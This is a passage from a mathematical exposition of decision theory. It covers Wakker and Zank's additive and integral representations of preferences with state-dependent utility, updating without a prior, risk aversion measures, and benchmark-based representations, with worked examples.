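This version requires stronger assumptions than the theorem for monetary outcomes, which needs only the four original conditions. Pointwise monotonicity is easy to accept, but nobody could check the density of simple acts by observing choices, and the existence of certainty equivalents is a substantial assumption about preference that is unnecessary when outcomes are monetary.

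Theorem 16 also requires a person's ranking of outcomes to be the same in every state. This is hardly a restriction for money, but it often is for baskets of goods. A basket with more fuel and less food may be better in a severe winter and worse in a mild one, and such preferences violate the theorem's monotonicity conditions. Wakker and Zank left it to future research to extend the theorem to such cases without the anomalies of Example 4. In *An additively separable representation in the Savage framework* (2010), Hill obtained an additive representation that requires neither P3 nor P4.

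## Updating and risk attitudes without a probability

The additive theorem describes a person's preferences at one moment, without any probability. Those preferences change when the person learns something new, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for this change, starts from a prior probability. The usual definition of risk aversion, which compares an act with its expected payment, also needs a probability. Wakker and Zank showed that updating carries over to their functional V almost unchanged, but that common assumptions about risk attitudes do not.

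### Bayes' rule as reweighting

Suppose the householder reads a long-range forecast of a hard winter. The forecasters issue it before 60 percent of the winters whose severity turns out to be 1/2 or more, and before 30 percent of the milder ones. These percentages are the forecast's likelihoods. Since the likelihood is constant within each half of the severity range, the forecast only helps her judge which half the severity will fall in. Wakker and Zank make the same assumption in general, with one likelihood λⱼ for each event Aⱼ of a finite partition.

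For someone with a prior P and a single utility U, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each Aⱼ by λⱼ and then divides by the total, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The division changes no comparison between acts, so after the news the person ranks acts by

λ₁ ∫_A₁ U(f(s)) dP + … + λₙ ∫_Aₙ U(f(s)) dP.

If utility depends on the state, u(s, f(s)) replaces U(f(s)) and updating works in the same way. Wakker and Zank draw on a lemma by Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, which shows that if two combinations of probability and utility represent the same preferences before the news, they also represent the same preferences as each other after it.

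For example, one observer may think the householder regards all severities as equally likely, so that the forecast raises her probability for the severe half from 1/2 to 2/3. Another may attribute to her the density (1 + 2s)/2 and the utility that goes with it, and calculate that her probability rises from 5/8 to 10/13. The observers disagree about her beliefs before and after the forecast, but they predict the same choices.

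The split into probability and utility is therefore unnecessary. If V represents her preferences before the news,

λ₁V_A₁(f) + … + λₙV_Aₙ(f)

represents them afterwards. Only the ratios between the likelihoods matter, so the forecast simply doubles the contribution of the severe half. For the act f(s) = s, the two halves contributed 0.131 and 0.569, and the new total is 0.131 + 2 × 0.569, or about 1.269. A constant payment of y is now worth 1.5y + 0.875y³. The certainty equivalent of the act therefore rises from about 595 dollars to about 670.

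The factor applies to values, not to amounts of money. Before the forecast, a payment of 1 in the severe half was worth as much to her as 1.26 in the milder half. After the forecast, it is worth as much as 1.87. This is less than twice 1.26 because each extra dollar in the milder half matters more to her as the payment grows.

### Informative observations

So far the likelihoods have come from the forecasters' record. Wakker and Zank also characterise this kind of updating in terms of preferences alone. They call an observation informative with respect to a partition if, for each event Aⱼ in it, either Aⱼ is null after the observation or the person ranks any two acts that differ only on Aⱼ exactly as she did before.

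The householder meets this condition if the forecast never changes her mind about how to distribute money among severe winters, or among mild ones. She values a payment of 1 at 0.469 if s is above 3/4 and at 0.406 if s is between 1/2 and 3/4. Doubling both values does not change their order. If the forecast were also more common before the very worst winters, she would need a finer partition.

Theorem 13 assumes that her preferences before and after the observation both satisfy the conditions of the additive theorem. The observation is then informative with respect to the partition if and only if there are nonnegative numbers λⱼ such that the reweighted sum represents her new preferences.

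One direction is immediate, because an event with λⱼ = 0 becomes null, and multiplying V_Aⱼ by a positive number does not change the ranking of acts that differ only on Aⱼ.

For the other direction, let W be an additive representation of the new preferences, and set V_A(0) = W_A(0) = 0 for every event A. If Aⱼ is null after the news, W_Aⱼ is zero everywhere and λⱼ = 0. Otherwise, we can treat Aⱼ as a state space. V_Aⱼ and W_Aⱼ both additively represent the same preferences on it, so by the uniqueness result they differ at most in unit and zero. Their zeros agree, so W_Aⱼ = λⱼV_Aⱼ for some positive λⱼ. The factor λⱼ may differ across events because the condition does not restrict how she trades money in one event against money in another.

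The absence of atoms matters more here than in the additive theorem, where three non-null events are enough. If Aⱼ were a single state, the ranking of acts on it would reflect only a preference for more money over less. W_Aⱼ could then be any increasing function of V_Aⱼ, not just a multiple. With only two states, health and illness, the policyholder could change the shape of her utility in illness without changing any such ranking.

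### The sure-thing principle or the prior?

Wakker and Zank conclude that Bayesian updating depends on the sure-thing principle and can do without a prior. To see what the principle contributes, consider someone who has probabilities but violates it. He thinks a mild, an ordinary and a severe winter equally likely, and he ranks acts by their average payment plus their smallest payment. Act A pays 6 in a mild winter and 0 in an ordinary one, while act B pays 2 in both. The two acts pay the same amount in a severe winter:

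| Common payment in a severe winter | His value for A | His value for B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 4.00 |

Now he learns that the winter will not be severe. If he keeps to his original ranking, his choice between A and B depends on what he would have received in a winter that is no longer possible. If he ignores that payment and applies his rule to the two remaining winters, he values A at 3 and B at 4, so he chooses B even in cases where he had planned to choose A. Knowing his probabilities does not resolve this. In Machina and Schmeidler's theory, which keeps probabilities but drops the sure-thing principle, updated preferences also depend on what would have happened otherwise.

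The sure-thing principle removes the difficulty without requiring a probability. The description of the state can even include the forecast, so that acts may pay differently after different forecasts. The principle then gives the householder a definite ranking of what acts pay after a forecast of a hard winter, whatever they pay after any other forecast. If she is dynamically consistent, meaning that she carries out her plans when the time comes, she will use this ranking. Wakker and Zank connect this to the likelihood principle in statistics, which requires that the best decision after one observation not depend on what one would have done after a different observation.

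So their conclusion is right for decisions but does not extend to beliefs, because the householder cannot determine from V whether a severe winter now has probability 2/3 or 10/13. Determining that probability requires a richer theory. *Foundations of Bayesian Theory*, for example, gives conditions under which preferences determine a unique prior and its updating by Bayes' rule, even with state-dependent tastes.

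Theorem 13 is also weaker than Bayes' rule in that its likelihoods, the λⱼ, are subjective. One infers them from the person's preferences before and after the news, whereas a statistician takes likelihoods from a model of how the data arise, and Bayes' rule then determines the new probabilities. A householder who read the same forecast and tripled or halved the weight of severe winters would also satisfy the theorem. Wakker and Zank leave open when subjective likelihoods agree with objective ones.

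The factors need not reflect beliefs. If the householder learns instead that her boiler will fail in any severe winter, and this doubles the value of every payment in such a winter, her preferences change exactly as they did after the forecast. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* treats the claim that information changes beliefs and not tastes as a basic idea of Bayesian theory, but we cannot tell from the two preferences in Theorem 13 whether the claim is true.

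The same work describes how a wrong prior can lead to wrong predictions about insured people who can influence their risk. Suppose that after some news the policyholder can again halve her chance of illness, from 1/2 to 1/4, by looking after herself. Her insurance is so generous that her utility is 10 in health and 12 in illness. Her expected utility is 10.5 if she looks after herself and 11 if she does not, so she does not. An insurer who assumes half that utility in illness and twice the odds of illness would calculate 8.4 with care and about 7.3 without, and expect her to take care. The error comes from the division in Bayes' rule, which is harmless when it rescales all options equally, but here the divisor depends on how she behaves. Updating without a prior is therefore safe for the acts in Wakker and Zank's theorem, which do not affect the state, but not for choices that do.

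### Constant risk aversion

Economists often assume constant risk aversion, which means that a person's willingness to take a given risk does not depend on her wealth. Adding the same amount to every payment of an act then adds that amount to its certainty equivalent, so if f ~ x, then f + ε ~ x + ε for every positive ε.

Theorem 14 shows that this common assumption is incompatible with the householder's preferences. A person who satisfies the conditions of the additive theorem has constant risk aversion if and only if she maximises expected utility with the same utility function in every state, and that function is either

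U(x) = a + bx with b > 0, or U(x) = a + be^(cx) with bc > 0.

The act f(s) = s has a certainty equivalent of 0.595 for the householder before the forecast. With constant risk aversion, s + 1 would have one of 1.595, but its value is 3.95, which corresponds to a certain payment of about 1.66. The act 1 − s, which pays most in mild winters, changes in the other direction:

| Act | Certainty equivalent | After adding 1 to every payment | Increase |
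| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s | 0.595 | 1.661 | 1.07 |
| 1 − s | 0.491 | 1.407 | 0.92 |

She seems to become more tolerant of risk as she gets richer if we judge by the first act, but less tolerant if we judge by the second. In fact, the extra money raises the value of a further dollar more in severe winters than in mild ones, which favours the act that pays most in severe winters.

A short argument shows why the theorem holds, at least for smooth functions and two events. Suppose V₁(x) + V₂(y) represents preference. Under constant risk aversion, two acts that are equally good remain so after one adds ε to all their payments. The rate at which the person trades money between the events, V₁′(x)/V₂′(y), must therefore stay the same when x and y both increase by ε. This means that

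V₁′(x + ε)/V₁′(x) = V₂′(y + ε)/V₂′(y) for all x and y.

The left side does not involve y and the right side does not involve x, so both depend only on ε. Only exponential functions and constants have this property, so V₁′(x) = p₁e^(cx) and V₂′(y) = p₂e^(cy) with the same c. V₁ and V₂ then differ only by an added constant and a constant factor, which one can read as a probability. Wakker and Zank's own proof extends a 1996 result by Miyamoto and Wakker from finite partitions to all acts.

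The theorem rules out only state dependence that can be detected from choices. For example, money is worth more to Ann in a severe winter, but she still has constant risk aversion because her choices also fit Ben's state-independent utility.

Replacing payments with their logarithms gives a similar result for positive payments when relative risk aversion is constant. Wakker and Zank conjecture that even decreasing risk aversion would force utility to be the same in every state.

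### Karni's definition of risk aversion

By the usual definition, a person is risk-averse if she prefers getting the expected payment of an act for certain to the act itself. This definition fails for the policyholder. At fair prices, she chooses 12 in health and 9 in illness over a certain 11.25, which has the same expected value. She would count as risk-loving, although she only wants more money in the state where it is more useful to her.

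In *On the Correspondence Between Multivariate Risk Aversion and Risk Aversion with State-Dependent Preferences* (1981), Karni traces the problem to the use of certainty as a reference point. When utility does not depend on the state, a certain payment gives the person the same wealth, utility and marginal utility of wealth in every state. With state-dependent utility, a distribution of wealth that has one of these three properties generally lacks the other two. Karni keeps the third property and defines the reference set as the distributions of wealth that equalise marginal utility across states. These are the distributions a risk-averse person would choose if she could insure at fair prices.

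The policyholder's marginal utility is 1 in health and 3/√x in illness, so her reference set consists of all distributions that give her 9 in illness. Karni (1983), in *Risk Aversion of State-Dependent Utility Functions*, used such sets to define the risk premium. One finds the member of the reference set that is exactly as good as the risky prospect, and subtracts its expected value from that of the prospect. All three of these prospects have an expected value of 11.25, or 11,250 dollars:

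| Money in health and in illness | Usual risk premium (dollars) | Karni's risk premium (dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 and 6 | 46 | 76 |
| 11.25 and 11.25 | 0 | 31 |
| 12 and 9 | −32 | 0 |

On Karni's definition, then, a certain payment can carry a positive premium, while an unequal distribution can carry none.

One person is more risk-averse than another if her premium is at least as large for every prospect. Karni (1984), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis of Risk Aversion with State Dependent Preferences*, compares only people with the same reference set, because otherwise a difference in premiums could merely reflect different needs in illness. For such people, he gives an equivalent condition in terms of −u″/u′, the standard Arrow–Pratt measure of the curvature of utility. This ratio must be at least as large for the more risk-averse person in every state and at every level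 of wealth.

For example, suppose the policyholder's sister has the same beliefs and the same utility in health, but a utility of 9 ln x in illness. Her reference set is also the same, but her ratio in illness is 1/x, compared with 1/(2x) for the policyholder. Her premium for 13 and 6 is about 162 dollars. At the fair price of 0.25 per unit, both women buy 4 units of cover. At 0.27, the policyholder buys 1.8 units and her sister buys 2.9. Karni proves a corresponding result for flight insurance, that the more risk-averse of two comparable travellers buys more cover.

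The restriction to people with the same reference set is less arbitrary than it may seem. Karni (1981) showed that if the states are different sets of prices, two people have the same reference set exactly when they rank all baskets of goods the same way.

But his definition requires a probability, both for the expected values and for separating marginal utility from belief. The policyholder's choices also fit a probability of 1/2 for illness, with utilities of 1.5x and 3√x, and an observer who assumed these would conclude that her reference set gives her 1 in illness instead of 9. Insurance statistics may settle the matter for illness, but the additive theorem offers no such help with the householder's winters. (Adding a second risk, as *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities* does, does not remove the need for a probability.)

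*A Generalization of Pratt-Arrow Measure to Nonexpected-Utility Preferences* (Nau 2003) avoids this problem by using the person's risk-neutral probabilities. These are the prices at which she would buy or sell a little extra money in each state, and they combine belief with marginal utility. Without insurance, the policyholder would pay up to 0.29 per unit for a little cover against illness. After buying 4 units, she would pay at most 0.25 per unit for a little more. Nau measures local risk aversion by how quickly these prices change with wealth in each state. One can calculate this from the functions Vⱼ without knowing what she believes.

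## Writing the representation as an integral

The additive theorem does not give the worth of a payment in a single state, as the householder's formula, V(f) = ∫₀¹ [f(s) + s·f(s)³] ds, does. Wakker and Zank show in Theorem 12 that preferences meeting a stronger continuity condition can be represented by a formula of this kind. They offer the result for mathematical convenience, since it allows the use of standard integration methods. They say that the measure and the utilities in the integral add no empirical content to the functional V.

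### Continuity state by state

The events must now form a sigma-algebra. For the householder, we can take the smallest one that contains all the intervals between 0 and 1.

The stronger condition is pointwise continuity. Take a sequence of acts f₁, f₂, … whose payments all lie between two fixed amounts, with fₙ(s) converging to f(s) in every state s. Preference is pointwise continuous if every act strictly better than f is strictly better than fₙ from some n onwards, and every act strictly worse than f is strictly worse than fₙ from some n onwards.

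For example, let fₙ pay sⁿ. As n grows, the payment shrinks towards 0 in every state below 1 but stays at 1 when s = 1. The limit act pays 1 if s = 1 and nothing otherwise, and it is worth nothing to the householder. Supnorm continuity places no restriction on this sequence, because for every n there are states just below 1 in which sⁿ is still close to 1. Pointwise continuity requires the value of fₙ to approach 0. It does, since the value is 1/(n + 1) + 1/(3n + 2), which is 0.7 for n = 1, about 0.122 for n = 10 and about 0.013 for n = 100.

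The fixed bounds on the payments are necessary. As n grows, the act that pays n if s lies strictly between 0 and 1/n, and nothing otherwise, also converges to 0 in every state. But the householder values it at 1 + n/2, which grows without limit.

Pointwise continuity implies supnorm continuity, because acts that converge in supnorm to a bounded act also converge in every state and eventually stay within fixed bounds. The converse fails for the person who bets on which whole number someone will draw and thinks every number equally likely. However large n is, she gives the first n numbers probability zero, so an act that pays 1 if the number exceeds n is as good to her as 1 for certain. As n grows, these acts converge in every state to an act that pays nothing. She prefers each of them to 1/2 for certain, which she prefers to their limit. Her preferences therefore violate pointwise continuity,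 and Theorem 12 excludes her belief, which Savage wanted to allow.

### The theorem

As before, acts are bounded and there are no atoms. According to Theorem 12, a preference is a strictly monotonic, pointwise continuous weak order that satisfies the sure-thing principle if and only if there are a countably additive measure μ on the events and a strictly increasing function U_s for every state s such that the integral

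∫ U_s(f(s)) dμ(s)

represents the preference and is itself pointwise continuous.

Berton and colleagues restate one direction for three disjoint non-null events and state explicitly that U_s(x) has a finite integral for every amount x. Castagnoli and LiCalzi give a version for payments between two fixed amounts a and b, and their proof does not rely on Wakker and Zank's. The theorem also holds for outcomes other than money if they form a connected scale with a countable set of outcomes that comes arbitrarily close to every outcome, as fractions do among amounts of money. Pointwise continuity then yields the certainty equivalents and the density of simple acts that were needed as assumptions in the additive theorem for general outcomes.

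The theorem has to require that the integral be pointwise continuous, because increasing utilities do not guarantee it. In the earlier example, a person's heating bill is s, and her utility for a payment x is x, plus 1 if x covers the bill. Her utility is strictly increasing in every state, and if all states are equally likely, her integral exists for every act. An act that pays exactly the bill is worth 1.5 to her. An act that pays 1/n less than the bill in every state is worth 0.5 − 1/n. As n grows, these acts converge pointwise to the first act, but their values approach 0.5 instead of 1.5.

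A preference represented by such an integral meets the four conditions. The sure-thing principle holds because the integral is additive, and the preference is pointwise continuous because the integral is. Strict monotonicity holds because any event A that is not null has positive measure. For amounts x > y, U_s(x) − U_s(y) is positive in every state, so its integral over A is positive.

That last step needs countable additivity. Suppose the person betting on whole numbers gets utility x/n from an amount x when the number drawn is n. She would prefer more money to less in every state. But for any x and any positive number, all but finitely many of the utilities x/n are smaller than that number, so their integral is zero. Every event would then be null for her.

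### From values to a measure

The other direction starts with a preference that meets the four conditions. It is supnorm-continuous, so the additive theorem provides a functional V. As in the proof of that theorem, V assigns 0 to receiving 0 on any event and 1 to a certain payment of 1, so the householder's values under V are two thirds of those her original formula gives.

V is pointwise continuous because the preference is. Suppose that fₙ converges to f in every state, within fixed bounds, but that infinitely many of the values V(fₙ) exceed V(f) by more than some positive ε. Then some constant payment x has a value strictly between V(f) and V(f) + ε. This payment is strictly better than f but strictly worse than infinitely many of the fₙ, which contradicts the pointwise continuity of the preference. The same argument works if infinitely many of the values are below V(f) by more than ε.

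The measure of an event A is now defined as the value of an act that pays 1 on A and 0 elsewhere:

μ(A) = V(1 on A, 0 elsewhere).

For the householder, μ has density (1 + s)/1.5 with respect to length, which means that μ(A) is the integral of this function over A.

To see why μ is countably additive, divide the states above 0 into the intervals from 1/2 to 1, from 1/4 to 1/2, from 1/8 to 1/4 and so on, and pay the householder 1 on the first n of them. As n grows, these acts converge in every state to the act that pays 1 whenever s is above 0. Their values must therefore converge to the value of that act. The first three intervals have measures of about 0.583, 0.229 and 0.099, and the running totals of 0.583, 0.813 and 0.911 approach 1. The argument works for any infinite sequence of disjoint events. It also works for any act f in place of the payment of 1, so V_A(f), the value of receiving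 f on A, is countably additive in A as well. (It may be negative, since f may involve losses.)

By strict monotonicity, μ(A) is zero exactly when A is null.

### Densities

The next step uses the Radon–Nikodym theorem, a standard result about pairs of measures. Let μ be a finite, countably additive measure. Let ν be another countably additive set function on the same events, possibly with negative values, that is zero on every part of any event to which μ gives zero. Then there is a function δ on the states such that

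ν(A) = ∫_A δ(s) dμ(s) for every event A.

This function is the density of ν with respect to μ. For example, if a rod is made of uneven material, integrating its density along the length of any piece gives the mass of that piece.

For each amount x, the value V_A(x) of receiving x on A meets these requirements, so it has a density δₓ with respect to μ. Wakker and Zank use this density as the utility of x:

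U_s(x) = δₓ(s).

We can think of it as the value of receiving x on a small event around s, divided by the value of receiving 1 there. For the householder, receiving 2 if s lies between 0.5 and 0.6 is worth about 4.13 times as much as receiving 1. If s must lie between 0.5 and 0.51, the ratio is about 4.01. As the interval shrinks towards 0.5 the ratio approaches 4, which is U_s(2) for s = 0.5. In general, her utility is

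U_s(x) = (x + s·x³)/(1 + s).

Multiplying this by the density of μ gives (x + s·x³)/1.5, so the integral is her original formula in the new unit.

This form of the Radon–Nikodym theorem requires countable additivity. Wakker and Zank say that deriving a state-dependent utility without it would require axioms about null events and a version of the theorem for finitely additive measures. They leave this to future research.

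### How a bad choice of densities breaks the representation

A density is unique only up to a null event. Changing δₓ(s) in any single state of measure zero leaves every integral of δₓ the same. Functions that differ in this way are versions of the same density. For one amount x, any version will do, but an act may pay infinitely many different amounts, and then the choice of version matters.

Wakker and Zank show this in their Example 24. The states are the numbers from 0 to 1, and a person ranks acts by their expected payment under the uniform distribution. The obvious density for an amount x is the constant x, which gives U_s(x) = x. For every x strictly between 0 and 1, they then change the density to 0 in the state s = x. Each changed function is still a correct density for its amount, because it differs from the original in only one state.

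The act f(s) = s pays 0.3 in the state 0.3, where the utility of 0.3 is now 0. Its payoff also has utility 0 in every other state between 0 and 1, so the integral of U_s(f(s)) is 0. But the person values this act at 0.5 and strictly prefers it to nothing. The utilities also no longer increase with money. In the state 0.3, a payoff of 0.2 has utility 0.2, while a payoff of 0.3 has utility 0.

The problem cannot be seen from simple acts alone. A simple act pays only finitely many amounts, so it yields a changed value in at most finitely many states, and these have measure zero. The act f(s) = s yields a changed value in every state between 0 and 1. Each change is confined to a null event, but there is one such event for every number between 0 and 1, and together they cover almost the whole state space. Countable additivity guarantees only that the union of countably many null events is null,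 and there are uncountably many numbers between 0 and 1.

### Aligning the densities over the fractions

The fractions form a sequence, and Wakker and Zank use this to choose the densities. If p and q are fractions and p > q, then receiving p on any event is worth at least as much as receiving q there, so the density for p must be at least as large as the density for q, except on a null event. There are only countably many such pairs, so a single null event contains all the exceptions. On that event, one can replace the density for every fraction p with the number p. Then, whenever p > q, the density for p is at least as large as the density for q in every state.

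For an amount x that is not a fraction, the density lies between the densities for smaller fractions and those for larger ones, except on a null event. We can redefine the density on that event so that the same bounds hold there. Since there is a fraction between any two different amounts, the density never decreases in any state as the amount rises.

This repairs Example 24. The state 0.3 belongs to the null event on which the fractions are out of order, so every fraction p again has utility p there. In the state 1/√2, only the utility of the amount 1/√2 was wrong. Since 1/√2 is not a fraction, the utilities of all fractions were already correct. Fractions below 1/√2 have utilities arbitrarily close to 1/√2, and so do fractions above it, so the amount 1/√2 must have utility 1/√2.

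The utilities must also be strictly increasing. If two fractions p > q had the same utility in every state of some event A, receiving p on A would be worth as much as receiving q, so A would have to be null. There are again only countably many pairs, so one null event contains every state in which two fractions have the same utility. Setting U_s(x) = x on that event makes the utility strictly increasing in every state. Berton and colleagues give a shorter argument, using densities only for fractions and giving every other amount the greatest lower bound of the utilities of the fractions above it.

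### From simple acts to the integral

For a simple act, the integral equals V. If the act yields x₁ on A₁, x₂ on A₂ and so on, then V is the sum of the terms V_Aⱼ(xⱼ), and each term is by definition the integral of U_s(xⱼ) over Aⱼ.

Any other act f lies between simple acts g and h, with g(s) ≤ f(s) ≤ h(s) in every state s. Since each U_s is increasing, the integral for f lies between the integrals for g and h, which are V(g) and V(h). As in the additive theorem, V(g) and V(h) both converge to V(f) as the rounding gets finer, so the integral for f equals V(f).

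With the bad densities of Example 24, this argument fails at its first step. Rounding s down to the nearest hundredth gives an act whose utility is within 0.01 of s in almost every state. But the utility of the larger payment s is 0, so the integral for f does not lie between the integrals for the other acts.

The same enclosure works on every event separately. Each act f has its own density δ_f, and in principle δ_f(s) could depend on everything f pays. The proof shows that, outside a null event, δ_f(s) = U_s(f(s)), so δ_f(s) depends only on what f pays in state s. This extends the sure-thing principle from events to single states.

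### Why the measure is not a belief

The measure μ is countably additive and assigns 1 to the whole state space, so it has the form of a probability, and one might take it for the householder's belief about the winter. It assigns 0.625/1.5, or about 0.417, to the milder half of winters and about 0.583 to the more severe half.

These figures depend on measuring events by a payment of 1. The construction sets the utility of 1 to 1 in every state, so any difference between states in what that payment is worth to her goes into μ. Wakker and Zank point out that any two amounts α > β could replace 1 and 0. The measure of A would then be the gain in V from receiving α instead of β on A, divided by the gain from receiving α instead of β for certain. An observer who assumed that α and β had the same utilities in every state would use this formula to infer her probabilities.

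Suppose we keep 0 but use 2 in place of 1. In her original formula, a payment of 2 on A is worth the integral of 2 + 8s over A, and a certain payment of 2 is worth 6. The new measure has density (2 + 8s)/6, and the matching utility is (x + s·x³)/(2 + 8s), which is 1 at x = 2 in every state. The product of density and utility is (x + s·x³)/6, which is her original formula divided by 6, so her preferences have not changed. But the measure of the milder half has fallen from about 0.417 to 0.333.

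| Payment used to measure events (thousands of dollars) | Density of the measure | Measure of s ≤ 0.5 | Measure of s ≤ 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | (0.5 + 0.125s)/0.5625 | 0.472 | 0.573 |
| 1 | (1 + s)/1.5 | 0.417 | 0.520 |
| 2 | (2 + 8s)/6 | 0.333 | 0.440 |
| 10 | (10 + 1,000s)/510 | 0.255 | 0.365 |

The last column shows why she violates P4. The event that s is at most 0.6 has a larger measure than its complement when the payment is 1, and a smaller one when the payment is 2. Each measure ranks events by how she would bet on them for a given payment, so her preferred bet changes with the payment.

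A payment of √2, or about 1,414 dollars, gives the density (1 + 2s)/2, which is one of the beliefs we could attribute to her. Equal likelihood of all severities is another, but no pair of amounts α > β produces it, because the resulting density is proportional to (α − β) + s·(α³ − β³), which always rises with s. If she regards all severities as equally likely, every measure from this construction misrepresents her beliefs.

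Equal likelihood appears only in the limit as the payment shrinks towards 0. Wakker and Zank mention a 1993 approach of this kind, in which Karni and Schmeidler assume that the utility function for every state is 0 at 0 and has the same slope there. This would yield equal likelihood for the householder, but the assumption about slopes cannot be checked from her choices, and neither can the assumption about 0 and 1.

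Castagnoli and LiCalzi take the two amounts to be the highest and lowest available payments, b and a. Their measure of A is the value of paying b on A and a elsewhere. They note that it is positive exactly when A is not null, and they consider this consistent with the usual reading of such a measure as the person's belief. But being positive on exactly the non-null events is a weak test of whether a measure represents belief. If the highest payment rose from 1,000 to 2,000 dollars, the householder's measure for a mild winter would fall from 0.417 to 0.333, though she had learned nothing about the weather.

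### What is unique

Theorem 12 also describes all the other integrals that represent the same preference. A measure μ* with strictly increasing utilities U*_s can replace μ and U_s exactly when μ* has the same null events as μ and, outside a null event,

U*_s(x) = τ(s) + σ·δ(s)·U_s(x),

where σ is a positive constant, τ is a measurable function of the state, and δ is now the density of μ with respect to μ*. (For the values of acts to be finite, τ must also have a finite integral.)

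The factor δ(s) undoes the change of measure. When the householder's measure changes from the one based on 1 to the one based on 2, δ(s) is 4(1 + s)/(2 + 8s). This is 2 in the mildest winter and 0.8 in the most severe, so the new measure gives mild winters less weight and the new utility compensates. The constant σ is 1/4 because 2 for certain is worth four times as much to her as 1 for certain. The function τ allows for things like her enjoyment of snow, which doesn't depend on what an act pays.

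For finitely many states, *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) credits Wakker with a theorem that the axioms hold if and only if every belief that gives all states positive probability can be paired with a continuous state-dependent utility so that together they represent the preferences.

The preference does determine which events have measure zero, provided that utility must increase strictly in every state. Without this requirement, one could give a null event positive measure and make utility constant there. The requirement is a convention about μ, and it can make μ differ from belief even more than the choice of a payment does. Baccelli's political expert, for instance, expects a victory, but μ gives it measure zero because the event is null for her.

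To prove uniqueness, Wakker and Zank first convert both integrals to the same measure, zero and unit. They then consider acts that pay one amount on an event A and another on its complement, where neither event is null. Both integrals are additive on these acts, so by the uniqueness of additive representations they assign the same value to each amount on A. The two utilities therefore have the same integral over every such event, so they agree outside a null event.

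### A measure given in advance

The uniqueness clause shows that the measure Grodal and Mertens took as given matters only through its null events, because the utilities can be adjusted to fit any other measure with the same null events.

Length does not have the right null events if the householder thinks there is a 10 percent chance that s will be exactly 0. The three-event version of Theorem 12 derives them from her preferences. Suppose she spreads the other 90 percent evenly and keeps the same utility. A sure payment of 1 is worth 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 = 1.45 in her original unit. Of this, 0.1 comes from s = 0, so μ gives that event 0.1/1.45, or about 0.069. With a payment of 2, the figure would be 0.2/5.6, or about 0.036. Both numbers are positive because the event matters to her, but neither is her probability of 0.1.

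Grodal and Mertens were more general in another respect. Their outcomes could be any points in a separable metric space, such as baskets of goods, and they imposed connectedness on the preferences instead of on the outcomes.

### Continuous utilities and the question left open

The functions U_s in Theorem 12 are strictly increasing, but their continuity is not part of the theorem. Wakker and Zank prove in their Lemma 27 that if these functions are continuous, the integral is pointwise continuous.

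Suppose that fₙ(s) converges to f(s) in every state s and that all payments lie between y and x. Since each U_s is continuous, U_s(fₙ(s)) converges to U_s(f(s)). It also stays between U_s(y) and U_s(x), which both have finite integrals. Lebesgue's dominated convergence theorem then implies that the integral of U_s(fₙ(s)) converges to the integral of U_s(f(s)), so V(fₙ) converges to V(f).

Wakker and Zank use the lemma to argue that pointwise continuity is not overly restrictive, since continuous utilities are a common assumption. The argument works only if the measure is countably additive. The person who thinks every whole number is equally likely could have the same continuous utility for money in every state, and her preferences would still violate pointwise continuity.

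They could not settle the converse, that pointwise continuous preferences imply continuous utilities. Taken literally, the converse is false, because one can always put a jump into the utility in a single state of measure zero. The open question is whether one can remove all jumps by changing the utilities on a null event.

This is straightforward for any single amount x, because as amounts rise towards x, their values on every event A approach V_A(x), so the utilities can jump at x only on a null event. But the null event may be different for every x, and because there are uncountably many amounts, the union of these events may not be null. For example, at any given amount, the utility of the person with the heating bill jumps in only one state, the one where the bill is exactly that amount, yet it jumps somewhere in every state between 0 and 1. Her preferences are not pointwise continuous,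 so she is not a counterexample, but Wakker and Zank had no proof that pointwise continuity excludes every such case. The question stayed open for 25 years, until Berton and colleagues proved in 2024 that one can always choose continuous utilities.

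## Two later representations: random benchmarks and evaluation measures

The integral in Theorem 12 uses a measure to weigh the states and a separate utility function for each state to value amounts of money. Two later theorems replace the measure and the utility functions with a single measure on pairs (s, x) of a state and an outcome.

### The chance of reaching a target

Castagnoli and LiCalzi begin with an investor, Julia, who wants to have enough money when she retires. The payoff f of an investment depends on factors such as the business cycle, which make up her states. The amount β she will need is also uncertain, but it depends partly on other factors, such as her health. She ranks investments by P(f ≥ β), the probability that the payoff covers the need. They call β a benchmark.

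Savage would advise enlarging the state space to include Julia's health. She would then have to rank imaginary investments whose payoff depends on whether she is ill. Castagnoli and LiCalzi keep the original acts and derive both the benchmark and P from her preferences among them.

To see how this relates to state-dependent utility, suppose that all payments lie between a and b. Draw the states along the bottom of a rectangle and the amounts from a to b up its side. An act f reaches the benchmark when the point (s, β) lies on or below the graph of f, so P(f ≥ β) is the measure of the region under the graph. If f pays x₁ on A₁, x₂ on A₂ and so on, this region consists of rectangles, and

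P(f ≥ β) = P(A₁ × [a, x₁]) + … + P(Aₙ × [a, xₙ]).

This is an additive representation with V_A(x) = P(A × [a, x]). Conversely, we can normalize any additive representation so that V_A(a) = 0 for every event A and V(b) = 1, and then define P by the same formula. The part of the rectangle between amounts y and x then has measure V_A(x) − V_A(y), which is what the person gains if her payment on A rises from y to x. This is never negative because more money is never worse. The normalization determines V uniquely, so P is unique.

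For the householder, let payments run from 0 to 1. A certain payment of 1 is worth 1.5 in her original formula, so we divide everything by 1.5. P then has density (1 + 3st²)/1.5 at severity s and amount t, which is the rescaled marginal utility of money at that point. It divides among four regions as follows:

| Benchmark | Milder half of winters | More severe half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.385 |
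| At most 0.5 | 0.177 | 0.198 |

An act that pays 0.5 in the milder half and 1 in the more severe half covers every region except the one at the top left, so it reaches the benchmark with probability 0.760. Dividing the act's value under the original formula, 1.141, by 1.5 gives the same probability.

She chooses as if she had to meet a bill of unknown size that tends to be larger in severe winters. The probability that the bill is at most 0.5 is 0.5 in the mildest winter and about 0.31 in the most severe. The bill need not exist, since its distribution function in state s is the same function as the utility (x + s·x³)/(1 + s) from the integral representation.

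The idea of valuing something by measuring a region comes from the economist Uzi Segal, who applied it to probability distributions in 1989. Wakker found an error in the statement of Segal's theorem, and Segal corrected it in 1993.

### Independence and expected utility

Suppose that knowing the state tells us nothing about the benchmark. Then P(A × [a, x]) is the probability of A multiplied by F(x), the probability that the benchmark is at most x. The value of a simple act becomes

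P(A₁)F(x₁) + … + P(Aₙ)F(xₙ),

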